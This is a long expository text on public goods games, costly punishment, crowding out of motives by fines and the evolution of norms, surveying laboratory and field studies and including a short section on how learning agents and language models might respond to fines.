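What a group achieves depends on its mix of conditional cooperators and egoists. Suppose that conditional cooperators in the five-player game feel guilt worth 8 units if they keep while at least three others contribute, and no guilt otherwise. A group of five conditional cooperators can go on contributing. If an egoist replaces one of them, each of the remaining four still sees three others contributing, so they continue and the egoist gets 26 units. With two egoists, each cooperator sees only two others contributing and feels no guilt about keeping, so all three stop and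 end up with 10 units each, even though they would have liked to cooperate.

Now suppose each of those three is also willing to pay 1 unit to fine each free-rider 3 units. An egoist who doesn't contribute gains 6 but loses 9 in fines. If the egoists expect this, both contribute, all five players earn 20, and the punishers have nobody to fine. Two punishers would not be enough, because their fines would only cancel the gain of 6.

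This helps explain why cooperation usually collapses without sanctions. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments without punishment, in which people began by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average. By the last round, 73 per cent of 1,042 people contributed nothing. Many of them were probably conditional cooperators rather than egoists. As *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* notes, conditional cooperators can object to free-riding only by ceasing to contribute. In one of Fehr and Gächter's groups, all four members were contributing nothing by the end of the game without punishment and everything by the end of the game with it, so either game alone would have given a misleading picture of their motives.

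### Choosing to live under sanctions

Those students could not choose whether their group allowed punishment. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave 84 people that choice. In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*).

Groups of 12 played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish one another. Members could spend 1 token to give someone 1 token or to take 3 away. People then played a public goods game with the others in their community. From the second round on, they could compare average contributions and earnings in both communities before choosing.

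In the original experiment, only 37 per cent chose the community with sanctions in the first round. The rest had reason to hesitate, since its members earned an average of 36.7 tokens a round before round 5, compared with 42.6 in the other community. After round 5, its members earned more, with an average of 47.1 tokens compared with 41.4. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen the community with sanctions, where they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community.

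Once the community with sanctions was doing better, most people could have joined it for the money. Before that, somebody had to punish free-riders, and only about 22 per cent of the community's high contributors did. A minority motivated to enforce the rules could thus create an institution that others joined out of self-interest.

Lo Iacono and colleagues tested 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, the results met all three standards the researchers had set in advance, which covered the popularity of sanctions, contributions and earnings. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the last round. In both Oxford and Warsaw, the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more than the one without. The basic result is therefore solid for European participants, but an exact replication can't show what would happen if punishment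 cost more.

### When people punish the cooperators

Willingness to punish doesn't always help cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token a student spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, students almost only punished people who had contributed less than they had. In others, including Muscat and Athens, they also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*. The possibility of punishment raised the average contribution in Melbourne from 4.9 tokens to 14.1. In Athens the average was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment clearly or weakly increased cooperation in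 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

Revenge seems to partly explain antisocial punishment. Across the whole sample, students who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they could guess it was the high contributors. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. With one group of students per city, these correlations can't establish causation, but they count against the idea that informal punishment simply makes up for weak courts.

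People who aren't students also punish unequal behaviour. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports experiments in 15 diverse populations, and in every one some people were willing to pay to punish it. The amount of punishment varied greatly between populations, and those that punished more tended to be more altruistic.

### What punishers want

A free-rider in a public goods game breaks a rule, costs the others money and ends up richer than they are, so someone who punishes the free-rider could be reacting to any of these. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) separated the motives by having 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six short games, each involving a possible theft.

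In two of the games, the participant starts with 70 pence and another player may steal 20 of them. If the thief started with 10 pence, the theft leaves the thief with 30 and the participant with 50. A participant who wants to enforce a rule against stealing will punish the thief, but one who only dislikes having less than others will not. If the thief started with 50 pence, the thief ends with 70 and the participant with 50, so both kinds of participant will punish the thief. The other games vary details such as whether a computer decides on the theft and whether the victim is a third person.

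About 43 per cent of people never punished. Another 13 per cent punished exactly as someone who disliked unequal payoffs would, either for themselves or for everyone. Only about 1 per cent exactly fitted the pattern for enforcing a norm. About 41 per cent fitted none of the patterns exactly. In a statistical model that allowed for occasional mistakes, the share for norm enforcement was larger, but still smaller than the share for equality. The players met only once, so anyone who punishes mainly to change people's behaviour had little reason to punish.

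If many punishers mainly want equality, they can enforce a norm without caring about the norm itself. This works in the public goods game because free-riders end up richest. It would work less well against a poor villager who took too much wood from the forest, since a fine would make the village more unequal.

People also learn from others how to react to violations. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would respond to everyday violations, such as someone swearing at a daycare centre. On average, participants said they would do nothing in 73 per cent of cases, gossip in 12 per cent, make a disparaging remark to the offender in 10 per cent, and avoid the offender in 5 per cent.

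Each participant then saw how 22 other people would react to new violations. For 15 of these, the researchers had selected the same response, such as gossip. When participants judged the original violations again, they chose that response more often. They had apparently picked up a metanorm about which punishment to use and applied it to different cases. But the answers were hypothetical, and 293 of the participants were women.

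In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), groups of ten students played a public goods game in which punishment worked better the more people joined in. Each group passed on written advice to the next, or some of its members stayed on. Over successive groups, the students got better at coordinating their punishment of free-riders. A person who is reluctant to punish alone may be willing to do it as part of an established practice.

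### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala, who with Hindriks defined institutions as rules in equilibrium, doubts that individuals' sacrifices to punish free-riders explain much cooperation in real life. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), he accepted that people punish in experiments, but found little evidence in anthropologists' reports that individuals make large sacrifices to punish free-riders on their own. Members of small societies usually gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice from each person. When they punish more harshly, they tend to organise it as a group. Participants in most experiments are anonymous and cannot talk, so paying to take someone's money may be the only way they can object.

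Ostrom's studies of real commons partly support Guala. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey. Every September the fishers drew lots for fishing spots, and then each moved one spot along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice at once if somebody had taken it, and had a selfish reason to object. The others would support him because the same thing could happen to them. Because of the rotation, monitoring took almost no extra effort and enforcement didn't depend on a taste for punishment.

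Elsewhere, people did need to watch one another or hire guards. Ostrom found that in long-lived commons the monitors were usually users themselves or answerable to the users, and that penalties were *graduated*, starting small and rising for serious or repeated offences. In the Japanese villages that hired detectives to protect their forests, a minor offender might only have to hand over some cash and sake, while a persistent one risked ostracism. Small penalties suit conditional cooperators because they remind someone who has broken a rule that others are watching, and reassure everyone else that free-riders are not taking advantage of them. Penalties have to rise because small ones would do little to stop a determined egoist.

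These cases show that people can maintain a commons for generations while using far fewer resources on enforcement than the laboratory groups did. Ostrom chose many of the cases because they had survived, so they can't show how often groups with the same arrangements fail.

The Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya, are a harder case for the view that sanctions that take little effort to impose are enough. They raid neighbouring peoples for livestock, and a warrior who hangs back is safer but can still benefit from the raid. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids. The raiding parties had several hundred men, most of whom were not related and did not deal with one another day to day. Some deserted or acted like cowards, and their communities punished them with fines and collective beatings.

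Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for this punishment. Mathew and Boyd argue that the norms of warfare benefit the whole Turkana population of about half a million people, so a man who helps punish a deserter gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Their evidence is limited because the researchers relied on men's reports and did not watch the raids or the punishments. According to the *Supporting Information*, Mathew collected the data over nine and a half months from men whom the team recruited in a town, because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous.

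The Turkana rarely leave punishment to one angry individual, so their example does not refute Guala's argument. The community first discusses whether a man deserves punishment, and members of his age group then carry it out together. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) uses the Turkana to illustrate how third-party punishment can become organised without a state or publicly funded police force.

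Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that laboratory groups tended to leave punishment to whichever member was best able to do it. They did this without discussion, and even when that member lost money.

The Turkana also have to deal with people who would rather leave punishment to others. Mathew (2017) argues that researchers may miss how people respond to this in countries where police and courts discourage people from punishing one another. The Turkana have no such authorities, and Mathew found that they disapprove of people who fail to punish as well as of deserters. A man who joins his age-mates in carrying out an agreed penalty is also less exposed to revenge than one who acts alone, and he risks their disapproval if he stays away. Even a mild sense that deserters deserve punishment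 may therefore be enough to make him take part.

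## Can rules and payments weaken the motives they rely on?

The five-player game adds a player's guilt to the fines they expect, which assumes that the fines don't change the guilt. But people may feel less guilty about keeping their units once they have to pay for it. Economists call it *crowding out* when an outside reward or penalty weakens an intrinsic motive, and *crowding in* when it strengthens one.

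### When motives don't add up

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, present a model that covers both effects. Adapted to a fine in the five-player game, it gives a player's total motive to contribute as

T = f + g(1 + c + mf).

Here f is the fine and g is the guilt the player would feel without a fine. The mere existence of a fine changes the guilt by a proportion c, and each unit of the fine changes it by a further proportion m. Both c and m are negative when the fine crowds out guilt and positive when it crowds guilt in. If both are zero, the two motives add up, as economists usually assume.

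Introducing a fine therefore changes the total by f, the direct effect, plus g(c + mf), the effect on guilt. The total falls when the player loses more guilt than the fine adds. Suppose a player would gain 6 units by keeping but feels guilt worth 7, so they contribute without a fine, and suppose any fine halves that guilt. With a fine of 2, the total is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, which is less than 6, so the player keeps. With a fine of 3, the total is 6.5, so the player contributes, but with a weaker motive than without a fine. Only a fine above 3.5 raises the total above the original 7.

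Crowding out weakens motives most in people whose motives were strongest to begin with. If each unit of the fine reduces guilt by a tenth, that unit raises the total of fine and guilt by 0.3 for a player with guilt of 7, but lowers it by 0.2 for a player with guilt of 12. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite several experiments that found this pattern.

An incentive can also crowd out generosity even as it raises contributions. In an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala with 192 German students, a selfish player would have contributed 25 units to a public good without a bonus and 50 with a large bonus for the highest contributor. The students contributed 37 without the bonus and 53 with it, so the amount beyond what self-interest would explain fell from 12 units to 3.

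### Why an incentive might change a motive

An incentive can reveal something unwelcome about the person who offers it. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach had German students send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. In one version, the sender could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. For a given amount sent, partners returned less when the sender threatened a fine, and more when the sender could have threatened one but didn't. Only a third of senders made no threat, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who did.

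An incentive can also make a decision feel commercial rather than moral, even when nobody in the game chose to impose it. Third, it may reduce people's sense of autonomy. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40 per cent less after receiving toys as rewards. The children had probably not inferred anything bad about the adult, since a toy is unlikely to seem insulting.

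Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments by economists. About half fitted the explanation that incentives change how people see the decision, 29 per cent fitted the explanation that people take an incentive as bad news about whoever set it, and 25 per cent fitted the explanation that incentives reduce people's autonomy. Some experiments fitted more than one. Crowding in appeared in 31 per cent. These figures don't show how often incentives weaken or strengthen motives in ordinary life, because the experiments dealt with sharing and cooperation, where people had generous motives that an incentive could change.

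### Is a fine a price?

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks. From the fifth week until the start of the seventeenth, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for being more than ten minutes late. The other four never had a fine.

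| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents may have seen the teacher's help as a kindness they should not abuse, and then, once it had a price, as a service they could buy. This doesn't explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

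Their other explanation does not involve a moral motive. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, so their study may not show crowding out, even though it is the most famous example of it.

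Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to isolate the effect of treating a fine as a price. They paid people in advance for a task, and anyone who failed to do it left extra work for a partner. Fines paid to the partner did not change average performance, because people who cared about others performed worse with a fine and more selfish people performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that it could not compensate the partner, the people who cared about others performed better than without a fine. This supports the price explanation, but also shows that a small change in the rule can reverse the result.

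Fines for late parents worked better in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. After the town introduced them in its 32 children's centres in January 2013, late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d’une sanction*). The town had designed the policy with parents and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the policy differed from Haifa's in so many ways, and there were no centres without the fine for comparison, the study cannot show which feature mattered. The threat of exclusion alone would have removed the reassurance that the Haifa fine may have given parents.

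### A weak rule in a Colombian commons

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested a government-style rule on 112 villagers in rural Colombia who lived with a similar problem. In each round, villagers in groups of eight chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest, knowing that collecting more would worsen the water for everyone. The group did best if each person spent 1 month, but selfish players would each spend 6.

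After at least eight rounds, nine groups could talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five could not talk, but faced a limit of 1 month of collecting. Each villager had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected and fined 100 pesos for every month over the limit, so the expected penalty was 6.25 pesos a month. This was too small to make selfish players obey the limit, but enough to reduce their collecting from 6 months to 5 and raise their expected earnings by 73 per cent.

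At first the rule cut average collecting from more than 4 months to below 2. By the last three rounds collecting was back to 4.1 months, statistically no different from before the rule. Average earnings in those rounds were 366 pesos a round, down from 403 in the last three rounds before the rule. Penalties may account for about half of this fall, since they would average about 20 pesos a round at that level of collecting. The groups that could talk reduced their collecting from 4.4 months to 3.5, and their earnings rose from 370 pesos a round to 471.

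Cardenas and colleagues measured how far each villager's choice was from the most profitable one, given what the others did. Before the rule was introduced, the villagers who would later face it spent 3.5 fewer months collecting than would have been most profitable for them. By the end, the gap was 1.7 months. In four of the five groups it was close to zero, so villagers in those groups were acting almost as selfishly as standard theory predicts. The fifth group showed more restraint than before and earned 641 pesos a round, while the others earned 296.

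Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out concern for the group. The villagers may instead have cared as much as ever but lost confidence in one another. They heard the group's total after every round, so they could tell that others were breaking the rule, and conditional cooperators stop cooperating when they see others doing so. Either way, a badly enforced rule left most of these groups worse off.

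Later experiments in rural Colombia had the opposite result. In one that Cardenas published in 2004, villagers without a fine took 44 per cent less from a shared resource than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. A larger fine made almost no further difference, which suggests that the fine worked mainly by reminding villagers that their choices affected everyone. In another experiment, by Carlos Rodriguez-Sickert, Ricardo Guzmán and Cardenas, even a low fine sustained cooperation. Groups that rejected a proposed fine also cooperated at first, but their cooperation slowly collapsed.

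### Rules that people choose

People may respond differently to a rule if they chose it themselves. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found that a mild penalty had no significant effect on students' contributions when the experimenter imposed it, but students complied much more when they had voted for it. The difference is hard to interpret because groups that vote for a penalty may contain more cooperative people.

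Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. In their experiment, 276 American students in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would reduce a lone defector's payoff from 60 to 48. With the fine, a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

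The computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, chosen either by their group or by the computer. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it, and 58 per cent if the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent.

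When the researchers told some of the groups whose votes did not count how the majority had voted, their behaviour did not change. This suggests that the vote's effect did not come from telling people that most of their group wanted to cooperate. Points alone do not easily explain the cooperation either. With the fine, cooperating earns more on average only if the partner is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate, and in groups that had chosen the fine the actual rate was 72 per cent. The cooperators must have overestimated how likely their partners were to cooperate or cared about something besides points.

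*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) reanalysed these data with a different method and again found that voting increased cooperation, by about 13 percentage points. But voting made no significant difference in a new experiment, in which 216 students in Britain added up numbers and some groups voted on whether to be paid a flat fee or per correct answer. Each student's pay depended only on their own work. Voting may therefore matter mainly when people's payoffs depend on one another, perhaps because it changes what they expect others to do.

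### What remains when the incentive ends

If an incentive changes people's motives and not just their immediate response, the effect should last after the incentive ends. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a study by Stephan Meier of 11,379 Swiss students who could donate to funds for needy students. Donations rose while a sponsor matched them, but students who had experienced matching were less likely to donate afterwards. By contrast, when Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) temporarily paid Colombian farmers for conservation in an experiment, the farmers contributed at least as much after the payments stopped as they had before.

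Good enforcement may even leave people more generous. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation either earned more in the long run or did not. Those who had played in the cooperative setting then treated strangers more generously in one-off games. Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand found a similar effect with a central institution that punished free-riders. People who had played under stronger enforcement later gave more to strangers, but they were no more willing to pay to punish selfishness. An institution could therefore make its members more generous without making them more willing to enforce its rules themselves if the central authority disappeared.

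More enforcement does not always make people more trustworthy. In one experiment reviewed by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, people became more trustworthy after experiencing weak or strong contract enforcement, but less trustworthy after an intermediate level.

### Can a machine lose a motive?

A reinforcement learner with a fixed intrinsic penalty of 7 for keeping its units cannot lose that motive through crowding out. Learning changes the agent's actions but not its reward formula, so c and m are both zero. A fine of 2 raises its total motive to contribute to 9, and removing the fine returns it to 7. The penalty changes only if a programmer or another training process rewrites the reward.

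The agent's behaviour can still change. If someone pays it 2 units for keeping, it gains 8 by keeping, which exceeds the unchanged penalty of 7, so it learns to keep. An intrinsic reward can also have a fixed formula but depend on something that a fine affects. Suppose an agent's penalty is 0.8 units for every unit by which it out-earns the others. A lone free-rider earns 26 while the others earn 16, so its penalty is 8. If an outside authority fines it 5 units, its lead falls to 5 and its penalty to 4. The fine therefore raises the total deterrent only from 8 to 9. From the outside this would look like crowding out, but the agent's reward formula hasn't changed.

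Language-model agents are harder to predict. They learned from human writing, which treats a fine sometimes as a punishment and sometimes as a price, so their response may depend partly on how the prompt describes the fine. A direct test of crowding out would measure how much agents cooperate before, during and after a fine, and compare them with agents that never faced one. Randomly overriding the agents' votes on the fine, as Dal Bó and colleagues did with their participants' votes, could show whether voting itself affects cooperation. There seem to be no published tests of this kind yet.

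The closest experiments test whether incentives motivate language models at all. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that offered a $1,000 reward, threatened punishment, appealed to guilt or described a task as pointless. The prompts changed how motivated the models reported being and which tasks they chose. Discouraging prompts reliably made their work worse, but encouraging ones did not consistently make it better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between the outcomes models prefer and what they will work for. In its experiments, a sponsor promised to fund a cause if the model's translation or incident report won a contest. If models respond this weakly to stakes, a fine might affect them mostly through what it implies about how they should behave. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays, so any effect that continued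 after the fine was removed would last only as long as a record of the fine stayed in the agent's context or memory.

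## Where do the motives behind norms come from?

A programmer wrote the learning agent's penalty of 7 for keeping its units, but nobody programmed people to feel guilt or anger. Both emotions seem to leave the people who feel them worse off. In the five-player game, someone who feels guilty enough to contribute earns 6 units less than they would by keeping their units, and someone angry enough to punish others pays for each fine they impose. If people who earn more also have more children or imitators, these motives should gradually disappear.

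### Motives that other people can see

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists now call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In this approach, preferences such as guilt and anger determine how people behave, but only material payoffs determine how common each preference is in the next generation. However much someone enjoys punishing others, the motive spreads only if it raises their earnings.

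That can happen when other people know about the motive. Suppose that nearly everyone cares only about their own units, and that a player can pay 1 unit to take 7 from a free-rider. One rare player has a temper and will fine anyone who keeps their units, but is otherwise as selfish as the rest. If the other four know this, they all contribute, because the fine of 7 is more than the 6 they would gain by keeping their units. The hot-tempered player keeps theirs, has nobody to fine, and ends with 26. Players in ordinary groups earn 10, so hot tempers spread. As they do, the advantage shrinks, because hot-tempered players more often end up in the same group, where they deter each other and everyone earns 20.

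If nobody can tell that a player is hot-tempered, the other four keep their units as usual. The hot-tempered player pays 4 units to fine them and ends with 6, while selfish players in other groups earn 10, so hot tempers die out. Economists later proved a more general result. Roughly, if preferences are hidden and people meet at random in a large population, evolution leads them to act as if they cared only about material payoffs.

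A selfish player who only looks angry also gets the 26, so anger is worth faking. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, points out that because motives are hard to observe, signals of them must be costly to be reliable. If people can read such signals, even selfish people have a reason to prefer partners who enjoy following the rules. For example, a band that depends on sharing food would favour members who find sharing rewarding in itself.

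### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the evolution of norms with 20 agents that had no signals for recognising one another's motives. Each agent had two traits. *Boldness* determined when it broke the rule, and *vengefulness* was its probability of punishing a violation it saw.

| Action | Effect on the agent that acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
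| Breaking the rule | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Punishing a violation | −2 | −9 for the violator |
| Punishing a failure to punish (metanorms game only) | −2 | −9 for the agent that failed to punish |

In each round, every agent had one opportunity to break the rule. The computer drew a number between 0 and 1 as the chance that any given agent would see the violation, and the agent broke the rule if its boldness was higher than this number. After four rounds, agents whose payoffs were at least one standard deviation above average left two copies in the next generation. Those at least one standard deviation below left none, and the rest left one. Random mutations occasionally changed agents' traits.

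Axelrod ran this *norms game* five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Vengeful agents lowered their own scores by punishing, while everyone else benefited, so vengefulness declined and boldness then became an advantage.

He then added a metanorm, so that agents also punished those who saw a violation and ignored it. Suppose everyone else is vengeful and each agent has a 50 per cent chance of seeing what another does. An agent that ignores a violation saves 2 units, but on average nine of the other 18 agents see this and punish the agent, which loses 81 units in total. The norm became established in all five runs of this *metanorms game*.

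In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both of Axelrod's games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

The norm's success causes the trouble, because when everyone is vengeful, agents break the rule only if the chance of any given agent seeing them is below about 2.4 per cent. An agent that sees such a violation is therefore also unlikely to get caught ignoring it. If that chance is 1 per cent, ignoring a violation saves 2 units, while the expected loss from being punished for ignoring it is about 1.6. Forgiving agents then do better than vengeful ones, so vengefulness falls and boldness eventually returns.

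The result also depends on details that Axelrod had no particular reason to choose. An agent could gain at most 3 units a round by breaking the rule but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galán and Izquierdo divided the metanorm payoffs by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller payoffs more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about it. The norm also collapsed when they had agents reproduce by a different method, which repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher payoff. Oddly, raising the gain from breaking the rule from 3 to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs. More agents broke the rule where others could see them, so agents that ignored violations were caught more often.

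In Axelrod's model, a single trait governs both punishing violators and punishing those who fail to punish them. If the two could evolve separately, agents could follow the rule and leave enforcement to others, and Galán and Izquierdo think the norm would then be unlikely to last. The model therefore shows what a general urge to punish could achieve, at least for a while, but not why the two kinds of punishment should go together.

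### Selection between groups

Punishers can earn less than others in their group and still become more common overall if their groups do better than other groups. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson modelled this in 2003. In their simulations, people tend to copy those who earn more, a few people move between groups, and groups sometimes come into conflict. The group with fewer free-riders is more likely to win, and copies of its members then replace the losers.

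Conflict between groups could also spread a willingness to contribute without punishing, but selection within each group acts much more strongly against this trait than against a willingness to punish. In the five-player game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 6 units a round. Being willing to punish as well lowers it by only about 0.01 more when free-riding is rare, so even infrequent conflicts can offset this additional loss. The simulated populations maintained cooperation in much larger groups with punishment than without it.

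This works only if conflicts are frequent enough and few people move between groups, because movement makes the groups more alike. It also fails if monitoring uses a lot of people's resources. Punishers must already be common somewhere, since a lone punisher among free-riders has many people to fine. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) addresses this last problem by having punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too.

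Experiments offer some support. Baum and Richerson had groups of students pass advice from one generation to the next. Contributions stayed high when punishing someone cost 1 cent. At 2 cents, they fell but recovered after three or four generations. At 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, reasoned that if competition between groups had shaped people's willingness to punish, people should punish free-riders more when their group has a rival. Participants did punish free-riders more in that situation, but not cooperators. This fits the theory, but people may simply have learned from sport or work that free-riding does more damage when there is a rival.

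Group selection may also be unnecessary. In many models, a punisher punishes every free-rider every time, which becomes a heavy burden in a big group. In the simulations of *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, agents could punish only some of the time. When each agent in a group of 25 had a 10 per cent chance of punishing, there was about a 90 per cent chance that at least one would, which was enough for nearly 95 per cent cooperation. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, likewise argue that the design of rules largely reflects who can enforce them. On that view, some rules that seem to serve the whole group may exist because they serve its most powerful members.

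### Paying for punishment in advance

When nobody free-rides, a group cannot tell which members would have punished a free-rider, so it cannot hold anyone to that duty. In 2010 Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert compared *peer punishment*, in which individuals punish free-riders themselves, with *pool punishment*, in which people pay into a punishment fund before the game begins, as villagers might pay for a guard. The group can then easily identify anyone who hasn't paid into the fund, even when nobody free-rides.

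For example, suppose each of the five players pays a fee of 1 unit for a guard, who takes 7 units from anyone who doesn't contribute and 2 from anyone who doesn't pay the fee. If everyone contributes and pays the fee, each ends with 19. A player who skips only the fee or only the contribution ends with 18. Nobody gains by deviating, but everyone earns 1 unit less than they would under peer punishment with no free-riders.

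In the simulations, pool punishment took over only if it also fell on people who hadn't paid into the punishment fund. Otherwise peer punishers did better, since they spent nothing when there was nobody to punish. Players could also sit out the game for a modest fixed income. When everyone free-rides, people who sit out earn more than people who take part, and as groups shrink, cooperators get a chance to return. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2022) combines the option to sit out with selection between groups.

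### A capacity to internalise norms

People also have a more general capacity to internalise whatever norms they grow up with. Gintis argued in 2003 that a norm that disadvantages the people who follow it can spread by "hitchhiking" on this capacity if most of the other norms they internalise benefit them personally. Suppose that internalising norms about hygiene and hard work benefits a person by 8 units, but that they also internalise a norm of contributing, which leaves them 6 units worse off. The capacity still has a net benefit of 2 units, so it spreads. If the useful norms provided only 5 units, the capacity would disappear. Someone who internalised only the useful norms would do best of all, so the argument requires that people cannot easily pick and choose.

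*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) leaves out these outside benefits. In its simulations, agents can take part in collective action and punish those who don't. Each agent chooses what to do by weighing its material payoff against the value of following its group's norms. An inherited trait sets how much weight an agent gives the norms, and this weight is zero at the start.

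The ability to internalise norms evolved under a wide range of conditions, whether groups were struggling against nature or against one another. But it evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour far more, when the norm called for punishing free-riders as well as taking part. This may be because punishment narrows the gap between those who internalise the norm and those who don't. In the five-player game, players who internalise a norm that only calls for contributing lose 6 units each, while the others free-ride. If the norm also leads them to punish free-riders, the others have to contribute too. Most simulated agents ended up with an intermediate level of internalisation, though a few would sacrifice almost anything for the group and a few ignored norms entirely.

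*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extends this model and looks at groups of 16 that can act together more than 40 times during their members' lives. The "exapted" trait is a tendency to conform, which evolved for one purpose and later served another. But internalisation doesn't guarantee fairness. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (2020), agents first produce a resource together and then fight in pairs over their shares. The simulated societies started out equal and became cooperative and hierarchical.

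A person's norms can also change within a lifetime. *Modelling social norms* (2024) describes a model by Gavrilets in which a person's view of the right contribution, *y*, moves to

y′ = y + α(x − y) + β(X − y) + γ(G − y).

*x* is what the person contributed, *X* is the average they saw others contribute and *G* is what an authority recommends. The other three numbers set how strongly each of these pulls on the person's standard. Suppose a player thinks everyone should contribute 10, and the authority recommends the same, but the player contributed nothing and the other four contributed 5 on average. If all three pulls are 0.1, the player's standard drops to 8.5. In this model, people's commitment to a norm weakens somewhat when they break it or see others contribute less, so a motive that evolution has made possible still needs other people's behaviour to maintain it.

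### Inborn or learned?

These models usually treat the capacity for norms as a number that parents pass on to their offspring, and include little psychology. In the mid-2000s the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people learn the particular norms of their society but are born with two mental mechanisms for acquiring and following them. One picks up cues that a norm exists and works out what it requires. The other stores the norm and produces the motivation to follow it and to punish violators.

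In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that the evidence for an inborn mechanism for norms is much weaker than it looks. All societies have norms, but this may be because they found similar solutions to similar problems. The importance of norms doesn't show that they have an inborn mechanism, since reading is also important and is too recent an invention to have one. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game the "wrong" way, and six-year-olds give up something of their own to punish an unfair division, but they may have had plenty of chances to learn this from adults, who constantly reveal their attitudes in front of children.

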